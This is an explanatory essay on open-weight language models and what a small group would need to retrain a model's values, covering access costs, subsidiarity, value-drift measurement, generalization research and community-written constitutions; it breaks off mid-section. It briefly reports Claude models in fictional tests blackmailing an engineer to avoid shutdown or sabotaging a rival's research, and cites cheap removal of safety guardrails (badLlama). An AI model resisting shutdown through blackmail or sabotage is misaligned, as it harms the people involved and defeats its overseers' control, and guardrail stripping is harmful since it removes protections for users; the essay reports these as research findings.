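# Open weights and the cost of retraining a model's values

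## What releasing weights gives away, and the dispute over who gains

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on the numbers inside the trained model, which are called weights or parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, has 405 billion of them. Changing these numbers changes how the same program answers the same question.

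Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, usually without the training data or the full training code. These are called open weights, and anyone with a copy can in principle retrain the model to express values other than the developer's.

*Value authority* here means the power to decide which values a model expresses and to make that decision take effect. A small number of developers hold most of it today. Political scientists call the transfer of authority from a central body to smaller or more local ones devolution. Some people regard open weights as the only real devolution available in AI, since every other arrangement leaves the final decision with the developer. Critics reply that permission to retrain a model is of little use to a group without data, computing power and skilled people.

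### How a model comes by its values

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in very large amounts of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the actual next word more probable. This is the expensive stage. It takes thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) running for weeks or months, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). The text is full of values, though nobody writes any into the model at this stage. Some opinions appear far more often than others, and one language has millions of pages where another has a few hundred. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a sermon as readily as a party manifesto.

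Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant with a fairly steady character. Developers give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference optimization). Some work from a constitution, a written statement of the values and conduct they want the model to follow. If a parent asks whether to raise a child in a minority language when every school teaches in the majority one, the pretrained model might give any reply found on a parenting forum. The developer's own staff usually choose the post-training examples, which largely determine whether the assistant talks first about job prospects or grandparents, or refuses to take a side.

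An outsider who has the weights can do the same kind of work. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the harmless example of engineers retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes like him. It also mentions badLlama, a version of Meta's model without the original safeguards. That example is closer to changing a model's values, because people outside Meta changed what the model would refuse to do.

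### What comes with the download, and what does not

Although it is called "open," a typical release of model weights contains less than a release of open-source software, whose published code is all a programmer needs to rebuild the product.

| Ingredient | In a typical open-weight release? | Why a group that wants other values would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | The starting point for retraining |
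| Code to run the model | Usually | To get answers out of it |
| License | Yes, sometimes with limits on use | To know what the group may legally do |
| Pretraining data | Rarely | To trace where a habit came from, or to rebuild the model |
| Full training code and settings | Rarely | To repeat or alter the developer's own training |
| Post-training examples and comparisons | Rarely | To see how the developer arrived at the present values |
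| Computing power | No | To retrain the model and then to run it |
| Staff | No | To do any of this |

A few projects publish much more, Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI among them, but the best-known open models come from companies that do not.

Nobel and colleagues think the missing training data is decisive. Training compresses the data into weights and loses information, so nobody can reconstruct the data from the weights, just as nobody can recover a recipe from a cake. Outsiders can adjust the released model, but they cannot change its basic design or build its successor, and they have to wait for the original developer to make any substantial update. Nobel and colleagues say that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into something like Llama 3.

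The argument applies only partly to a group that wants different values, though, because such a group does not need to build Llama 3. Nobel and colleagues themselves say that a determined person can strip a model's safety guardrails for less than $200, so outsiders can make some fundamental changes to how a model behaves, although removing a refusal may be much easier than replacing it with a considered view. The missing data still hinders such a group, but less. It cannot look up which texts or marked pairs gave the model the habit it dislikes, so it has to proceed by trial and error. Tan and colleagues add that the fine-tuning and alignment work that makes models useful often stays private, so outsiders seldom see the stage that does most to set a model's conduct.

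Two hypothetical groups can download the same weights at the same time, free of charge. One is an association for a minority language, with 5,000 members, $25,000 to spend and one part-time engineer. It wants an assistant that treats the language as a living one and answers that parent in a way its members would recognize. The other is a national ministry with a supercomputer and the staff to run it.

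### The case for open weights

Because the association has the weights on its own disk, it can train the model on whatever it likes, within the license and the law, without anyone's consent. The owner of a closed model may allow some customization, but on the owner's terms. Nobel and colleagues note that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune through its own interface, but restricts the material they may use and requires them to keep the data on its servers.

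The developer also cannot take the file back. A company that runs a closed model can alter or retire it without notice, and a community that had built a school program on it would have to accept the change. This permanence makes the release worth having for a group that distrusts the developer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a well-known corporate skeptic of powerful open models, wrote in July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", and counted this among their dangers.

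Tan and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama license is explicitly revocable, and that Meta can attach new restrictions to later models or stop releasing them. A downloaded copy would still work after Meta revoked the license, but a registered association that obeys the law might have to stop using it. The association also has no claim on future models.

The third advantage is privacy, which Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, puts first. In his November 2026 essay for the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he writes that open weights "move power from corporations to the public" and imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where governments can demand them and spies or rogue employees can steal them. If she runs an open model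 on her own machine, nobody else sees them. Closed services also tend to require a credit card from a trusted bank, which by Gladstein's account excludes billions of people, while no one can stop a person from downloading a model. His foundation has worked with dozens of prominent activists over the past year, and he says activists have talked to AI agents to make online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

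Gladstein does the training himself, and his testimony on privacy is persuasive. But his examples are about using a model unobserved. A dissident who plans her march with an unmodified Llama still accepts Meta's choices about caution, tone and politics. Gladstein also acknowledges that running AI locally is "still in the early stages" and that the models that fit on a phone are too weak for the agents activists need. His claim that nobody can block a download seems slightly overstated. He directs readers to the website Hugging Face, which the same essay reports has been bought by the chipmaker Nvidia. A government can block a website and an owner can take a page down, although copies that people have already made will keep circulating.

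Industry made its own case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one from scratch. They also argue that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they ask the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. They also ask it to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which suggests that they don't think weights alone are enough.

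The first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir. Tom's Hardware observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, joined within days, and by August 3 the list had passed 270. Among the signatories, Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips; Dell and Lenovo sell the servers that hold them; Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power; and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge to run open models for customers. A few non-profits also signed, including Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but no name on the list appears to belong to a group representing a linguistic, religious or local community.

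Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position: Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to models that only it can run. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern badly, so it is a tendency at most. A commercial motive does not make an argument wrong, but it limits what the signatures can prove, because a company that rents out GPUs earns money when the association has to rent some for retraining, whether or not the retraining works.

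In his reply to the letter, Amodei opposes a ban, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees that they give customers greater control. He disagrees with the signatories about safety, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories and Amodei, the letter's most prominent corporate critic, therefore agree that control passes to whoever downloads the weights. The people who doubt this are outside the industry.

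### The objection from everything else a model needs

In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) divide AI into models, data, labor, software frameworks and computational power. They say openness can make a system more transparent and let others reuse and extend it, and they accept that the most open systems allow some oversight and experimentation. But because releasing a model does not change who controls the other components, they conclude that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI" and may even increase it. Their earlier working paper, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), argued that companies that release models get to set the standards on which others build, and benefit from the unpaid labor of open-source contributors. For example, volunteers who write a better tool for a company's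 model make that model more attractive.

On this view, the association would depend on several companies instead of one. It would start from one company's model, rent another's servers and run on a third's chips, and it could not replace any of them. Download figures from Tan and colleagues suggest how much users rely on large firms for the models they start from. In late May 2025, users were downloading one small Llama model about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2, both fully open models. They write that weights by themselves are "inert" and that only a small elite has the capital, computing power and engineering to use them.

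Control of the AI industry is different from authority over a model's values. A local newspaper can print what it likes on a press from a monopolist, so long as the press keeps working and spare parts stay affordable. The 2023 paper describes as closed the resources for building AI from scratch and for deploying large systems at scale. In a passage quoted in Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open*, Widder and colleagues make an exception for "individual tinkering". Retraining a mid-sized model for 5,000 people falls between tinkering and the industrial work they have in mind. If it is closer to tinkering, the association can have real authority over its own assistant while the industry stays as concentrated as before; otherwise, Widder and colleagues are right about values as well as markets. Which is true depends on what each step of the retraining costs, so general argument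 will not settle it.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives terms for describing those costs. It separates release, whether a developer makes a component available, from access, whether people can actually use it. It divides access into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware, money and labor. Technical usability covers the skills and interfaces people need to work with a component. Utility is how much the component benefits them once they can use it. Poor documentation, for example, can make a published model much less useful to researchers.

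The distinction is awkward for supporters of open weights because it means a closed model can be easier to access than an open one. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that in early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of GPUs. Anyone with an account could query Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $3 per million tokens (word pieces) of input. Smaller open models need far less hardware, but for a group that only wants answers, the closed service may well be more accessible. The open model has the advantage when the group wants to change something. Solaiman and colleagues say that local hosting allows unrestricted fine-tuning and keeps the version fixed, and that those with adequate computing power and technical skills can adapt the model. The ministry meets that condition, but it is unclear whether the association does.

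### Who ought to decide

The argument so far assumes that passing authority to smaller bodies is good. The usual reason is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the smallest body able to make it well (many versions add that larger bodies should help smaller ones decide well). The philosopher Follesdal, in *Subsidiarity*, defines it as a "rebuttable presumption for the more local unit", so anyone who wants to centralize a power has to show that the central body would achieve the relevant goals more efficiently or effectively.

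*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), drawing on Follesdal, distinguishes two grounds for the presumption. The first concerns who decides best, since local people often know things that the center does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) records the old argument that local decision-makers may have a better grasp of what people want, while central governments tend to ignore local variation. For example, the association's members know which word for a neighboring village is an insult, and a developer's staff in California almost certainly do not. The second ground is the worth of self-government. On this view, a community has reason to settle its own affairs even when an outsider would do so more competently.

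In the case of the association and the ministry, the two grounds can lead to different conclusions. The ministry might employ better linguists and train a better model of the minority language than the association ever could. If only the quality of the result counts, authority should perhaps stop at the ministry. If self-government also counts, the association has a claim against the ministry as much as against Meta. A ministry is more local than a foreign company but more central than a village, so a release that only ministries can exploit would move value authority from one center to another. That may be an improvement, but it is much less than the talk of handing power to the public implies.

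Subsidiarity also leaves open who counts as the local unit. Follesdal finds versions that shield local bodies from outside interference less convincing than versions that start from the interests of individuals, partly because the shielding versions provide no check on how local authorities treat their own people. The board of a language association, for example, can favor some members over others. Members who want the assistant to use their grandparents' spelling might find the board no easier to persuade than Meta.

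One of Follesdal's historical examples is Ganda society before the fourteenth century, in what is now Uganda. The head of a tribe who was unhappy with the chief could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction, and this possibility gave the tribes some power over the chief. Open weights give every user of a model a similar exit, but a threat to leave is effective only when the people who make it could manage on their own.

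### Permission, capacity and four questions

Releasing a model's weights gives people permission and capacity to retrain it in very different amounts. People have permission when nobody is entitled or able to forbid the retraining, and publication gives nearly the same permission to everyone. Capacity is the means to do the retraining, and publication adds to it only by sparing people the cost of the original training. That saving is enormous, but it leaves the association and the ministry exactly as far apart in money, machines and staff as they were. Value authority, which includes making a decision take effect, requires both permission and capacity.

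One can judge whether open release devolves authority to a group by asking four questions. The first is whether the group can decide on its own values, by a procedure its members accept, and put them in a form that somebody can train on. The ministry has committees and civil servants for this, while the association has a general meeting and may know better what its members think.

To carry out the decision, the group needs training examples, computing power and someone who can run the training and tell whether it worked. Whether a part-time engineer with $25,000 is enough depends on the size of the model and how deep the change has to go.

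A retrained model is useful only if the group can keep the model and run it. The group has to host it somewhere, pay for it every month, and retain access if a supplier changes its terms or the license lapses.

The association may need to revise the result, because members change their minds and newer models are faster and know more. Two years later, it may want a different answer for that parent, but the engineer may have moved away, leaving nobody who knows how the first version was made.

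## Deciding what counts as a changed value

The price of retraining a model depends on how much a group wants to change. The language association could spend ten minutes writing a paragraph of instructions for its assistant, or spend its whole $25,000 on training. Either way, it could tell its members that the assistant now takes the language seriously. The association therefore has to decide what result would satisfy it before it pays for anything.

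### An instruction, a stance and a disposition

The cheapest change is an instruction that the operator puts before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The association might write that the language is alive and that the assistant should never call it a dialect. The weights don't change. This also works on closed models, so a group that is satisfied with an instruction doesn't need open weights. The effect lasts only while the instruction is in place, and whoever runs the model can delete it.

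Retraining can change a model's stance on a topic. For example, when a parent asks whether to raise a child in a minority language, the retrained model favors the idea without being instructed to. But it may have learned only how to answer that kind of question. If a teacher asks it to plan a school open day, it may still write every sign and leaflet in the majority language.

A disposition shows in cases that the training didn't include. An assistant with the disposition the association wants would suggest bilingual signs for the open day even though the teacher never mentioned language. It would also keep its view when an uncle insists for five messages that the language has no future, unless he gives it a good reason to change its mind.

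The association has reason to insist on changing the model's disposition. Its members will ask thousands of questions that the board never foresaw, and if training has changed only a few stances, the original developer's choices will still determine the other answers. By this standard, a change is meaningful if the retrained model does better in unfamiliar situations and under pressure than the original model does with a good instruction. Some groups need much less, such as a museum that wants its audio guide to use local place names, for which an instruction is enough.

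### How to measure a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' stances and followed them through post-training. They treat a value as something hidden that shows in the positions a model takes on questions of judgment. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is such a question, while a question about the current immigration rate is not. A model's value on a topic *T* is then a set of three averages:

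$$v(T) = (\bar{p}_{\text{support}},\ \bar{p}_{\text{neutral}},\ \bar{p}_{\text{oppose}})$$

Each $\bar{p}$ is the probability that an answer supports, is neutral on, or opposes the topic, averaged over all the questions on that topic and several answers to each question.

Their questions come from a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They kept 550, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, climate action, religion and the death penalty. The model answers every question five times, because its word choice is partly random and its position may change from one answer to the next. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gives a probability for each of the three labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 verdicts by hand and found 92% agreement. One full round produces 2,750 answers, and they say the judge's cost kept them from using more questions.

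The comparison between rounds uses two measures. *Drift magnitude* is the later probability minus the earlier one. *Drift time* is the fraction of training steps that pass before a probability comes close to its eventual high or low point.

In an invented example, the association asks two questions about raising children in the language. Before retraining, the judge gives the five answers to the first question support probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.30. The answers to the second average 0.10, so support on the topic, the mean of the two averages, is 0.20. After retraining, the averages are 0.80 and 0.50, and support is 0.65.

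| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After retraining | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Drift magnitude | +0.45 | −0.40 | −0.05 |

The three drifts add up to zero because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. Most of the new support here came from neutrality, so the model has mainly stopped hedging. It showed little opposition to begin with. If the run lasted 1,000 steps and support neared its peak at step 120, the drift time is 0.12.

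Two questions are far too few for a test. With 50, chance in which questions are included can shift an average by up to about 0.14 either way, and with 20 by about 0.22, so the association should ignore small drifts. The method also doesn't measure reasons. "Yes, because bilingual children earn more" and "yes, because she will be able to talk to her grandmother" both count as support, though the association may care more about the difference in reasons than about the yes.

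### When training sets a stance

Bhatia and colleagues began with pretrained models in two sizes each, Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca contains machine-written examples of everyday tasks. Researchers usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, with no particular values in mind.

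The models' stances still shifted, and early in training. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, its neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38 within about the first 9% of training. The rise may have been even faster, because the authors saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps. Their settings imply about 6,000 steps in all, so 9% is close to the shortest time they could have detected.

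After training on Alpaca, the same model's neutrality rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way. Of the WildChat examples on the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. A closer look at 500 of the neutral WildChat examples found that 62% were refusals to take a position, which the paper attributes to GPT-3.5. Training on WildChat, which people choose for its natural conversation, had passed OpenAI's caution on to a Meta model.

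The association could give a model a stranger's values in the same way, and removing the examples that express them might not prevent this. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that removing answers with an unwanted trait from its Gemini models' fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly.

Preference optimization, the stage that uses pairs of answers, had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms on two popular public sets of pairs. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and then rewards answers that score well. DPO skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO also drops the frozen copy, and stops widening the gap once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. With one of the public sets, DPO moved support for immigration by 0.02 and support for climate action by 0.01.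 Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems a little strong for SimPO's shift of 0.27 toward climate action. The other support figures reported for that set are 0.20 or lower.

They attribute this to a small "value gap" in the public data, where the better and worse answers in a pair tend to differ in length, tone or style but take much the same position. To test this, they had a larger Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once for a position and once against it. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 and for abortion by 0.84. PPO still had almost no effect, probably because it penalizes the model for straying from its starting point.

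DPO also increased opposition when the researchers marked the opposing answers as better, by 0.46 for immigration and 0.90 for abortion. They conclude that DPO strengthens a leaning the model already has but only partly reverses one that runs against the training. The immigration result fits this conclusion better than the abortion result does.

Google DeepMind researchers found something similar in much larger models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished models. The two sets scored very similarly on a range of safety tests. The researchers warn against extending this result to other model families, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

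This is fairly good news for the association, because supervised fine-tuning is the simpler kind of post-training and seems to produce most of the change. If the association does use preference pairs, it will have to write its own, with answers that disagree about which language to recommend. A pair in which both answers recommend the majority language, one more politely, would train the model to be more polite without changing which language it recommends.

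### Whether the change carries over

The evidence on dispositions is less reassuring. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed misbehavior by its Claude models in fictional tests, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaged a rival's research. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turns down temptations much like those in the tests. Misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%.

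But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had mostly improved the score on one test. The authors point out that this can leave a developer worse off, because the test no longer reveals a problem that is still there.

A quite different dataset, in which the user rather than Claude faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, did better. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did better on the broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team left out the last step of making the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, misbehavior on the tests went back up to 19%.

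For the association, the test-like dataset would be 500 versions of the parent's question. A model trained on them would probably do very well on another version, but that result wouldn't show how it plans an open day. The better results came from training on varied cases with answers that gave reasons, but they were obtained with Anthropic's own models and training system, and the authors caution that other organizations may get different results. Anthropic was also often reinforcing a character it had already given Claude, whereas the association would be working against somebody else's choices.

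Smaller open models offer a closer comparison. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to put its final answers in a box, using only math problems, and then asked it about other things, such as what gift to buy. Trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of these answers. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. With an unrelated sentence instead, it boxed 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. So a stated reason helps, but part of the benefit may have little to do with the reason itself. Boxing answers is also very different from having an outlook on a language.

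Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested something closer to an outlook. They took four open pretrained models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and trained each on one value at a time, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. One of their two methods used 4,000 pairs of answers per value. In the test scenarios, two values conflicted and the model had to choose between two actions. Training on a value consistently made the models more likely to act on it. That is encouraging for a small group, since the models were modest in size and a few thousand examples were enough. However, a value that a company has already put in its constitution is probably easier to teach than one that pretraining data seldom mentions.

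Other results are discouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems had less effect as the tests became less like the stories. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests what models infer from people's preferences, found that every model tended to follow surface features of the preferences over the values behind them, even when explicitly instructed to do the opposite. If all the association's good answers happen to be short and folksy, its model may learn that style rather than the values behind the answers.

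In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which produced the most hopeful results here. The May experiments show that the effects of training can carry over to other contexts with good data, but they give no group a reason to assume that this has happened.

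A model's description of itself is also poor evidence. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits it wanted the model to have, early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. A test that stops after one question will also miss a model that gives way whenever someone objects. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

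### Changes nobody asked for

Training on one value can shift others. Liu and colleagues measured a shift as the share of the remaining distance to 100% that training closes, so a model that goes from acting on a value 40% of the time to 70% scores 0.5. They then tried to predict which values would move together. Predictions based on comparing the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with what happened, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on activity inside the model reached 0.45. The association's board therefore can't foresee side effects by reading through its list of values, however carefully drafted. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

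A more ordinary risk is that the model overdoes a good habit. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and each training example seemed reasonable. But the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". Similarly, an assistant trained on 5,000 answers praising a minority language may bring up the language when a member wants help with a tax form.

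Retraining can also make a model less capable. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training a model on another model's reasoning lowered its scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, and that mixing in the model's own ordinary answers prevented most of the loss.

### Taking out a habit and putting in an outlook

Removing a trained behavior is usually cheaper than instilling a new outlook, so the low price Nobel and colleagues put on removing a model's guardrails is weak evidence of what the association would have to pay.

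A refusal is one recognizable behavior, and a model that stops refusing uses abilities it already had from pretraining. A model given an outlook has to give suitable answers to questions the outlook's authors never listed, and if the pretraining text contained only a few hundred pages in the minority language, the model may have little to draw on. Success is also harder to recognize, because anyone can see whether a model refused, but two members of the association may reasonably disagree about whether an answer treats their language with respect.

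The difference in cost works against the association again after it has succeeded. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later, harmless fine-tuning could erase a trained behavior while leaving the model's general ability intact. If the engineer retrains the assistant the following spring to handle event bookings, the retraining may erase the values, and nobody will notice because the bookings will work well.

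### A checklist for the association

The association can test for all of this without a laboratory. The hours here are rough estimates for a first round, based on a member taking one minute to mark a short answer, two for a longer one and ten for a conversation.

| Check | What to do | Sign of success | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions first | Five members meet before training, write 50 questions about the language and agree on what a good answer contains. Keep the questions out of the training data. | Members agree on most of the model answers | 10 hours |
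| Stance | Ask all 50 questions five times each of the original model, the original with a good instruction, and the retrained model. Let a judge model score them. | Support rises by clearly more than 0.14 and at least matches the instructed original | 6 hours (engineer) |
| Judge | Two members each mark the same 100 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. | About 90% agreement with the judge | 3.5 hours |
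| Unfamiliar cases | Write 40 everyday requests that never raise the issue, such as a letter to a clinic or a plan for an open day. Two members mark the answers of the instructed original and the retrained model, without knowing which is which, and note the reasons given. | The retrained model wins clearly, for reasons the members recognize | 8 hours |
| Pressure | Hold 20 conversations of about six turns in which the user keeps objecting. A second member reads them. | The model gives way to good arguments and not to repetition | 5 hours |
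| Side effects | Compare old and new answers to 60 unrelated requests, and run a public test of general ability. | No lectures about the language, and little or no loss of ability | 6 hours (4 for the engineer) |
| Survival | Repeat the stance, unfamiliar-case and pressure checks after any later training. | Results stay close to the first round | 10 hours each time |

The first six checks take about 39 hours, 10 of which must come from the engineer. Having the judge model read the stance check's 750 answers costs just over a dollar, at roughly 500 tokens per answer and $3 per million tokens. The cost would stay small even if the minority language needed several times as many tokens per sentence.

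A bigger worry is that the judge may not read the language well enough. The 92% agreement in *Value Drifts* comes from a prominent model judging immigration and abortion, subjects widely argued over in its training data. If a judge agrees with the association's members only 60% of the time, the members have to mark the stance answers themselves. One reader would need 12.5 hours to mark all 750, which a model could do in a few minutes. The ministry could hire a team to do this and test thousands of cases, but it would have to recruit speakers of the language, while the association already has 5,000.

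Some of the checks should come before any training. If the original model with a well-written instruction already handles the open day and stands up to the uncle, the association can use that instruction instead of retraining and save most of its $25,000.

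## Writing the values down and making training data

An instruction and a retraining run both start from a text that says how the assistant should behave. The association has to agree on that text first. If it then decides to retrain, it also has to turn the text into training examples.

### Agreeing on a text

Borrowing another group's constitution has become harder. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The 2023 version was a list of short rules from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, so another group could easily have taken some and left the rest. The current version ties its values together in a hierarchy, with an argument for each, so a borrower has to accept most of it or rewrite it heavily.

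They propose that countries write their own, and use Denmark as their example. The text should have five properties:

| Property | What it requires | In the association |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | A fixed procedure for moving from one version to the next, with every change visible | The annual meeting reviews the text and publishes the changes |
| Modular | Separate sections that people can revise one at a time | A new rule on spelling leaves the rule on schools alone |
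| Justifiable | A stated source or reason for each provision | "Members voted for this in March" |
| Positional | A statement of who wrote the text and for whom | Six of the nine drafters are retired teachers, and the text says so |
| Legitimate | Terms that everyone affected could accept after free discussion | Younger speakers and learners take part too |

More unusually, Beltoft and colleagues want the text to record disagreement. A provision is *settled* if discussion ends without serious objection. It is *contested* if people still disagree after an informed discussion, the disagreement is between groups and not just individuals, and facts can't resolve it. The text then includes a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing. The same committee drafts all of them, since a minority version written by somebody else would probably be worse. A provision is *underdetermined*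 if the drafters deliberately leave it open, for instance because users live under conflicting laws.

Members of the association would disagree about spelling, because older members want their grandparents' spelling and the schools teach another. *Living constitutions* leaves open what a model should do in such a case. The model might present both positions, use the main version unless someone chooses the other, or refer the question to a person.

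Even when values are recorded carefully, training can distort them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly disagree. They trained three models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the mixture under all five training sequences the researchers used. Having the models reason before answering brought the results close to the original proportions.

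If 70% of the association's examples use the school spelling, the assistant will therefore probably use it more than 70% of the time. It would be safer to give the model a rule, such as matching the user's spelling.

### A committee under attack

If anyone may propose a provision, people may propose harmful ones. Beltoft and colleagues tested their procedure in a simulation where 1,000 citizens propose and challenge provisions and a committee of 50 decides on them. The model's developers hold 25 seats and always act in good faith. Randomly drawn citizens hold the other 25. Some citizens are saboteurs, who either propose harmful provisions or flood the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run passes if at least 90% of the provisions in the finished text are harmless.

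At least 95% of the 30 runs passed with 55% saboteurs when the saboteurs proposed harmful provisions, and with 80% when they only made sham claims. Beltoft and colleagues summarize this as robustness against 50% bad actors among citizens, provided that 75% of the committee acts in good faith. The 75% follows from the 50%, because if half the citizens are saboteurs, they will hold about half of the 25 citizen seats, or a quarter of the committee.

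The voting rules explain most of the result. An honest member wrongly votes for a harmful proposal 15% of the time, and a saboteur votes for it 95% of the time. With 37.5 honest members and 12.5 saboteurs on average, a harmful proposal can expect

$$37.5 \times 0.15 + 12.5 \times 0.95 \approx 17.5$$

votes, and it needs 25. The outcome depends heavily on the developers' seats. When at least three-quarters of citizens were saboteurs and developers held only a quarter of the seats, typically none of the finished text was harmless. When developers held three-quarters, nearly all of it was. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this protection reduces the citizens' real power.

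The simulation can't show how people would behave, because its probabilities are assumptions. Each provision in it has a hidden label, harmful or not, but a dispute over spelling has no such label, and two honest members can vote opposite ways. The simulated saboteurs never coordinate, but real ones might. No one trained a model on a finished text, so the simulation doesn't show whether a model would follow one.

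For a group as small as the association, time is a bigger worry than sabotage. The simulated committee handles 20 items a round for 100 rounds. At five minutes an item, that would take each member 167 hours and the whole committee more than 8,000. Even without saboteurs, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had made it into the text. The association also cannot fill 25 developer seats, since its only developer is the part-time engineer.

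It does have a general meeting that can adopt the text by vote. That gives its members more power than they would have in most public consultations, including one that Anthropic ran on an AI constitution, where somebody else makes the final decision. A committee of nine that spent 45 minutes on each of ten statements would need about 68 person-hours, which volunteers could manage over a winter.

Two of the ten statements might read:

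- "I treat the language as a living one. I offer to use it in everyday tasks where it would help, and I don't lecture anyone about it."
- "I write in the school spelling, and I use the older spelling with anyone who writes that way or asks for it."

The statement about everyday use is settled, but the one about spelling is contested, and its minority version makes the older spelling the default. Both describe what the assistant is like rather than giving it a procedure such as "when a user asks for a text, first check...". In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with procedures while training four models to be cautious with money, and descriptions worked better on all four. Adding more worked examples to the text usually made the results worse.

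### From ten statements to a dataset

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe for writing down a model's values and turning them into training data, along with their code, data and trained models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B to take on each of 11 characters, one at a time.

They first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. In one, the "loving" character promises "genuine care, compassion, and kindness in all interactions". They tried the statements on early models and revised the wording when the results weren't what they wanted.

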